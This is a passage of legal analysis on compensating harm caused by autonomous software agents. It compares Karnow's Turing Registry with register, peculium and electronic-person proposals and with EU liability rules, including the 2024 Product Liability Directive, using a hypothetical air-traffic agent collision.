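In their 2004 paper, Chopra and White describe a "Turing register" that would list agents and their principals, the people or companies they act for, much as governments now register companies. They cite Karnow and two German scholars, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, for this idea. The description fits Wettig and Zehendner's proposal much better than Karnow's. As Koops and colleagues report, Wettig and Zehendner wanted companies to enter their agents in a public register that recorded what each agent was competent to do and the limit of its liability. Anyone about to contract with an agent could then check whether it could pay. They were developing a suggestion Tom Allen and Robin Widdison made in 1996, the year of Karnow's article.

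Karnow's Registry would itself pay for the damage an agent caused. Suppose a travel-booking agent blocks out five floors of a hotel by mistake. The hotel could use a register like Wettig and Zehendner's to find out who owned the agent and how much the agent could pay. It would still have to sue and, unless the law also made the agent strictly liable, prove that somebody was at fault. Under Karnow's scheme, the hotel would claim directly from the Registry.

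Chopra and White also cite Ian Kerr, later a co-editor of *Robot Law*, who objected in 1999 that the costs of a Turing registry might outweigh its benefits. They were discussing contracts, where the benefits are modest because, in their view, the law has simpler ways to make an agent's contracts binding. A registry for accidents would be more useful if Karnow is right that the victims would otherwise get nothing, but it would also cost more, since somebody would have to assess every agent and computers across the network would have to check every message.

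Karnow wrote that this overhead "might be high, but that is irrelevant", because he wanted only to show that certification was possible. He added in a note that the overhead might not be prohibitive, since the new Java language already monitored foreign programs for viruses. But it clearly matters to whether anyone should build a Registry. Kerr's objection is also stronger if courts can find a human liable by describing the harm broadly, as Kowert thinks American courts tend to do, because victims would then need the Registry less.

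### Whether the Registry could identify an agent

Koops and colleagues write that it is "not altogether clear" how the Registry solves the problem of identifying an agent that keeps changing and has no stable boundaries. Their summary leaves out Karnow's answer, the encrypted tag on every message.

The tag would work well for deciding which messages to let in and for settling simple claims. If the hotel received a tagged message to block out five floors, a certified agent was involved, and the Registry would not need to identify which one.

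Causation would be harder to establish in a collision. Alef might send thousands of tagged messages in the minute before two planes hit each other, but their presence does not show that the planes would otherwise have missed. Because the Registry pays only if a certified agent was a cause in fact, somebody would have to reconstruct what happened. This is easier than finding a proximate cause, because it is enough to find one message without which the planes would have missed, but it still means investigating the kind of system that Karnow had called a snarled tangle of cause and effect.

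Karnow also allowed for competing registries. If three of them had certified the agents involved in one collision, they would have to divide the payment and might well argue over whose agents mattered most. They could avoid that dispute by agreeing on shares in advance, much as the court in *Sindell* divided liability among drug manufacturers by market share.

The tag is least useful for setting premiums. Suppose the Registry examines a program that only books hotels, and charges a small premium. The program then rewrites itself until it also reroutes aircraft. Its tag is still valid, so other computers still admit it, but its premium was set for a much safer program. The viruses that gave Karnow the idea can likewise become more dangerous while the stable part of their genetic sequence stays the same. The Registry could re-examine agents periodically, or raise the premium after each accident,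 as car insurers do. Either would help, but an agent that changes from moment to moment could do a great deal of damage between examinations.

Theft is also a risk, because an agent that runs on other people's computers would have to carry whatever it used to produce the tag, and the owner of one of those computers might copy it. Karnow's answer therefore resolves much of the doubt about identification, but the Registry still could not be sure what risk it was insuring.

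### Agents without personhood

Much of the debate over personhood grew out of contracts rather than accidents. Suppose a shop's program sells a $2,000 camera for $2. If the law treats the program as a tool, the shop is bound by the sale. If the test is what a reasonable customer would have believed, the shop can avoid the sale, because the customer should have recognised a mistake. Chopra and White also consider treating the program as a legal agent, like a sales clerk with authority to sell within certain limits. The shop would then be bound only if it had authorised the program to make such a sale or had led customers to believe it had.

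An agent in this sense need not be a legal person. Roman slaves made contracts for their masters without being legal persons. Personhood would let customers sue the program itself for exceeding its authority, but Chopra and White thought customers would lose little without that option. They concluded that contracts alone did not justify making programs legal persons.

They left open the possibility of granting personhood for other reasons. They expected that a legislature might have to introduce it, perhaps through a registration system, and that a program's ability to hold and pay out money would be an important consideration. They did not think consciousness was required, since companies are legal persons and people in comas remain legal persons.

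Chopra and White argue for personhood in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, whose chapter on tort Calo criticised. In Chapter 5 they discuss dependent and independent legal personality separately. A company is a dependent person because it has its own rights and duties but can act only through people, while a competent adult is an independent person. Dependent personality would be the smaller change for programs, since a human or a company would still act for them. But it would not solve Karnow's problem, because the law would have to decide which programs belonged to Alef before anyone could act for it.

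Pagallo, in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), distinguishes between robots as tools of human interaction and robots as proper agents in law. He expects disputes to vary by field of law. Lawyers may disagree in criminal law about immunity when armies use robot soldiers, in contract about whether some trading robots should be accountable themselves, and in tort about how strict liability and negligence apply to service robots.

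Pagallo worries that, in contract, a trading robot could ruin its owner. He thinks insurance or a "digital peculium" is a sounder approach than strict liability, which is meant to control accidents by reducing the amount of a risky activity. In Roman law, a peculium was property that a master let a slave manage, and people who traded with the slave could generally claim against the master only up to its value. A trading robot would have a similar fund. If the fund held €50,000 and the robot ran up debts of €80,000, its creditors would get €50,000 and the owner would lose no more than that.

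A peculium resembles the Turing Registry because in both schemes somebody sets money aside beforehand to pay for what a machine does. But the Registry pools its premiums, so payments for many harmless agents can cover one agent's disaster, whereas a peculium covers only the robot it belongs to. A peculium also works only if the creditor knows which robot to claim against. Someone who has made a contract with a trading robot will usually know that, but if Alef flew a plane into a mountain, the passengers' families would not know which of its thousands of agents to claim against.

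## Electronic persons and liability rules in the European Union

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider new ways to compensate people harmed by robots. These ways included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register, and a status of "electronic person", under which a robot would itself be liable for the damage it caused. Karnow's Turing Registry had combined versions of the first three in 1996, and his "epers" of 1994 were electronic persons in name. But the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) does not cite him. Neither does the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), which sixteen experts wrote after the Commission asked them whether existing law was adequate.

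Any influence would therefore have to be indirect. According to van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), Parliament's technology assessment panel commissioned a study of the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", networks of computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. The study was for a working group chaired by Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament. A second study for the European Parliament commented on the draft resolution. Both studies shared a subject with Karnow, but this is not evidence that anyone used his work. RoboLaw, a research project funded by the EU, described many earlier legal studies of software agents as "sketchy" and lacking concrete rules, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. That description hardly fits Karnow's Registry, which included premiums and encrypted certificates.

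Ugo Pagallo is a more promising link because he was a member of the expert group, which also cites his 2018 article in its discussion of legal personality. But that article is about whether robots should be legal persons or merely agents that can make contracts, and Karnow's argument concerned neither. The experts' example of a proposal for AI personhood from the last century is a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum.

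### Paragraph 59 and the Turing Registry

The European Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The resolution created no law. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of options when it assessed the impact of future legislation.

Parliament's reasoning resembles Karnow's. Parliament argued that, under traditional rules, it would be impossible to identify who should pay when a robot decides for itself. It also noted that robots that learn from their own experience behave in unforeseeable ways. Unlike Karnow, it kept open the option of strict liability.

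Under the insurance option, producers or owners would have to insure their robots, as drivers insure their cars. Under Karnow's proposal, developers would also pay in advance, but no law would require them to. More importantly, as Karnow himself pointed out, liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable, which his scheme does not require. Combining compulsory insurance with strict liability would remove most of this difference.

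The compensation fund is closer to the Registry. Parliament wanted it to pay for uninsured damage, and perhaps for more. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed might have their liability limited in return. Parliament also asked whether to have one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once when the robot went on sale or periodically throughout its life. Periodic payments would suit machines that become more dangerous after their first assessment, which posed a problem for Karnow's premiums.

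Parliament's register is the part of its proposal least like Karnow's scheme. Each robot would have a number linking it to its fund, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. Wettig and Zehendner proposed much the same kind of public register. Numbering works for a delivery robot, which remains one object even when its software changes. But Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so the aircraft that Alef flies might have numbers, while the agents that move between them would not. Karnow's tag would cover those agents too, because it travels with messages.

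Karnow's Registry has no equivalent of the electronic person. Parliament suggested the status only in the long run, for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". In the same resolution, it said that responsibility must for now lie with a human. It wanted the responsibility of a robot's trainer to increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, just as Karnow wanted more intelligent agents to cost more to certify.

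### The case against electronic persons, and for them

In April 2018 a group of AI and robotics experts objected in an open letter to the Commission. Pagallo (2018) reports in *Apples, oranges, robots* that they rejected three models for a robot's legal status. They argued that the natural person model would give the robot human rights, that the company model would require people to represent and direct it, and that the trust model, in which one person manages property for another, would require a human trustee. They also thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and they denied that liability for damage would be impossible to prove. Only this last objection affects Karnow's proposal. If it is correct, victims have less need of his Registry, which does not depend on any of the three models.

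The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected personhood for more practical reasons. It thought that people or companies could generally be held responsible for the risks behind any harm, and that where they could not, new laws aimed at them would be better than a new kind of legal person. Its example is a driverless car that is liable for its own accidents, which means someone has to give the car money or pay for its insurance. If the funds are too small, victims will try to sue whoever benefits from the car. If they are sufficient, victims receive the same compensation as under ordinary liability and insurance, and the car's personhood is "a mere formality".

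Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, adds that businesses would have an incentive to protect themselves by transferring risk to electronic persons. The law allows something similar with companies because this encourages investment, but he thinks the accountability gaps that AI personhood is meant to fill are often overstated.

The best argument for the proposal is that electronic personhood could be useful even as a formality. The expert group imagines a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The cause might be an original defect, an update the retailer missed, an employee overloading the robot, a hacker interfering with it, teenagers jumping on it, or a roof tile hitting it. If the robot were an electronic person with a fund of €1 million, the pedestrian could claim against the robot, and the retailer and manufacturer could argue afterwards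 about who should refill the fund. Pagallo considers it an empirical question whether such arrangements are useful for contracts and business, and recommends legal experiments like Japan's special zones.

The pedestrian could get the same result more simply if the retailer were strictly liable for its robots. Electronic personhood would be more useful where no single business is in charge, as with Alef, but it would still be hard to decide which agents belonged to the person. By 2020 the European Parliament had abandoned the idea. In a resolution on civil liability for AI that refers to the experts' report, it accepted that some harm might be impossible to trace to a human decision. It concluded that those who create, maintain or control the risk should be liable, and that AI systems did not need legal personality (European Parliament, 2020).

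### From fault to presumptions

The expert group discusses a problem very similar to Karnow's claim that an AI's misjudgment is a superseding cause. It writes that a machine's autonomy "may be seen as breaking the causal link" between a person's conduct and the damage. It proposes attributing all of the machine's actions to its operator, the person who benefits from the machine and controls its risk. California's AB 316 is more modest, since it removes a defence without making anyone liable.

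The experts also proposed treating a machine like a human assistant. If a hospital would be liable for a surgeon's mistake, it should be liable for the same mistake by a surgical robot, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Courts would compare the robot with a human surgeon until robots became better than surgeons, and then with other robots on the market. An airport could be liable for Alef as it would be for a human controller.

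Victims would still have to prove what happened. The experts contrasted a smoke detector that fails because of bad wiring, which an inspector can see, with one that fails because of a software error. They recommended that manufacturers build machines to keep logs, and that courts draw conclusions against anyone who withheld them. If two driverless cars crashed after exchanging signals about which should go first, and one owner refused to produce her car's records, the court would presume that her car had signalled it would give way.

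The Commission adopted part of this approach in the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022, which covered fault-based claims. A victim would have to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the AI's behaviour, unless the defendant disproved it.

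If Alef's designers had carelessly let it work from late radar data, for example, the families of people killed in a collision would not have had to show how the late data led to Alef's mistake. This would have eased the difficulty Huberman described, but only if the families could first find a careless act.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to the differing laws of the member states. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), the history of European technology regulation begins with the 2017 resolution and is headed "a great reversal".

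### A collision under the revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023) explains that under the 1985 directive on defective products, victims had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect had caused the damage. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), keeps this rule but makes both points easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market from that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", because otherwise neither directive would have covered a product first sold on the 9th.

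Suppose Alef enters service in 2027 and directs one aircraft into another over France. The passengers' families sue the company that supplied the agent in the control tower. Because the directive counts software as a product, they must prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but not that the company was careless. In judging the agent's safety, the court must consider its ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

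If the families have a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose its evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the families show that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the collision. Once the families establish a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". A collision is typical of defective air traffic control, so the families would not have to explain how one agent's report led to another's mistake. The company can rebut each presumption.

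If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the families need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the collision, is likely. The National Law Review quotes the directive's justification, that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes. Under that ruling, if a group of devices failed significantly more often than normal, a court could treat each of them as defective without proof that the particular patient's device was faulty.

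Under the directive, the court also does not have to choose one responsible cause. If several companies are liable for the collision, the families can recover the whole sum from any of them. The tower company cannot reduce what it owes them by showing that a third party's act contributed. A company whose own product was defective would have a weak defence if it relied on Karnow's remark that all and none of Alef's elements had caused an error.

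The families may still be unable to tell whose product that was. Suppose the evidence shows that one of three agents, each from a different company, malfunctioned, and that each has a one-third chance of being the one. If the court takes "likely" to mean more likely than not, it cannot presume a defect in any of them, although one was certainly defective. The expert group had recommended that companies that cooperated in supplying a single "commercial and technological unit" all be liable if one element of it had caused the damage and the victim could not tell which. The directive has no such rule, and makes companies jointly liable only if each is individually liable.

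The families would have a stronger claim against a company that had sold Alef as a complete system, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it connected to its product or allowed others to connect. Karnow describes no such company. A pilot who wrote an agent for a private plane, outside any commercial activity, would not be liable under the directive.

The directive also keeps a defence from the old law that depends on foreseeability. A company escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the company still controlled it. The expert group wanted to exclude this defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, which is how Karnow described intelligent agents. The tower company would argue that nobody could have discovered that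 Alef would confuse a loss of height with a fuel leak, while the families would argue that everyone knew it sometimes chose bad analogies. The outcome may depend on the country, since member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them.

The directive and the Registry cover different losses. The directive compensates people for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use for work. It would pay nothing to an airline whose database an agent scrambled or a hotel that lost its Christmas bookings, though the Registry would have paid both. If Alef diverted electricity from a neighbourhood and a patient's ventilator stopped, the patient's family could sue under the directive but could not have claimed from the Registry.

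If nobody can be held liable, or those liable are insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without using public money. A scheme that charged the makers of air traffic agents would closely resemble the Turing Registry. But the directive provides for such schemes only where a defective product caused the damage, whereas the Registry would have paid for damage caused by an agent that worked as designed and still made a disastrous choice.
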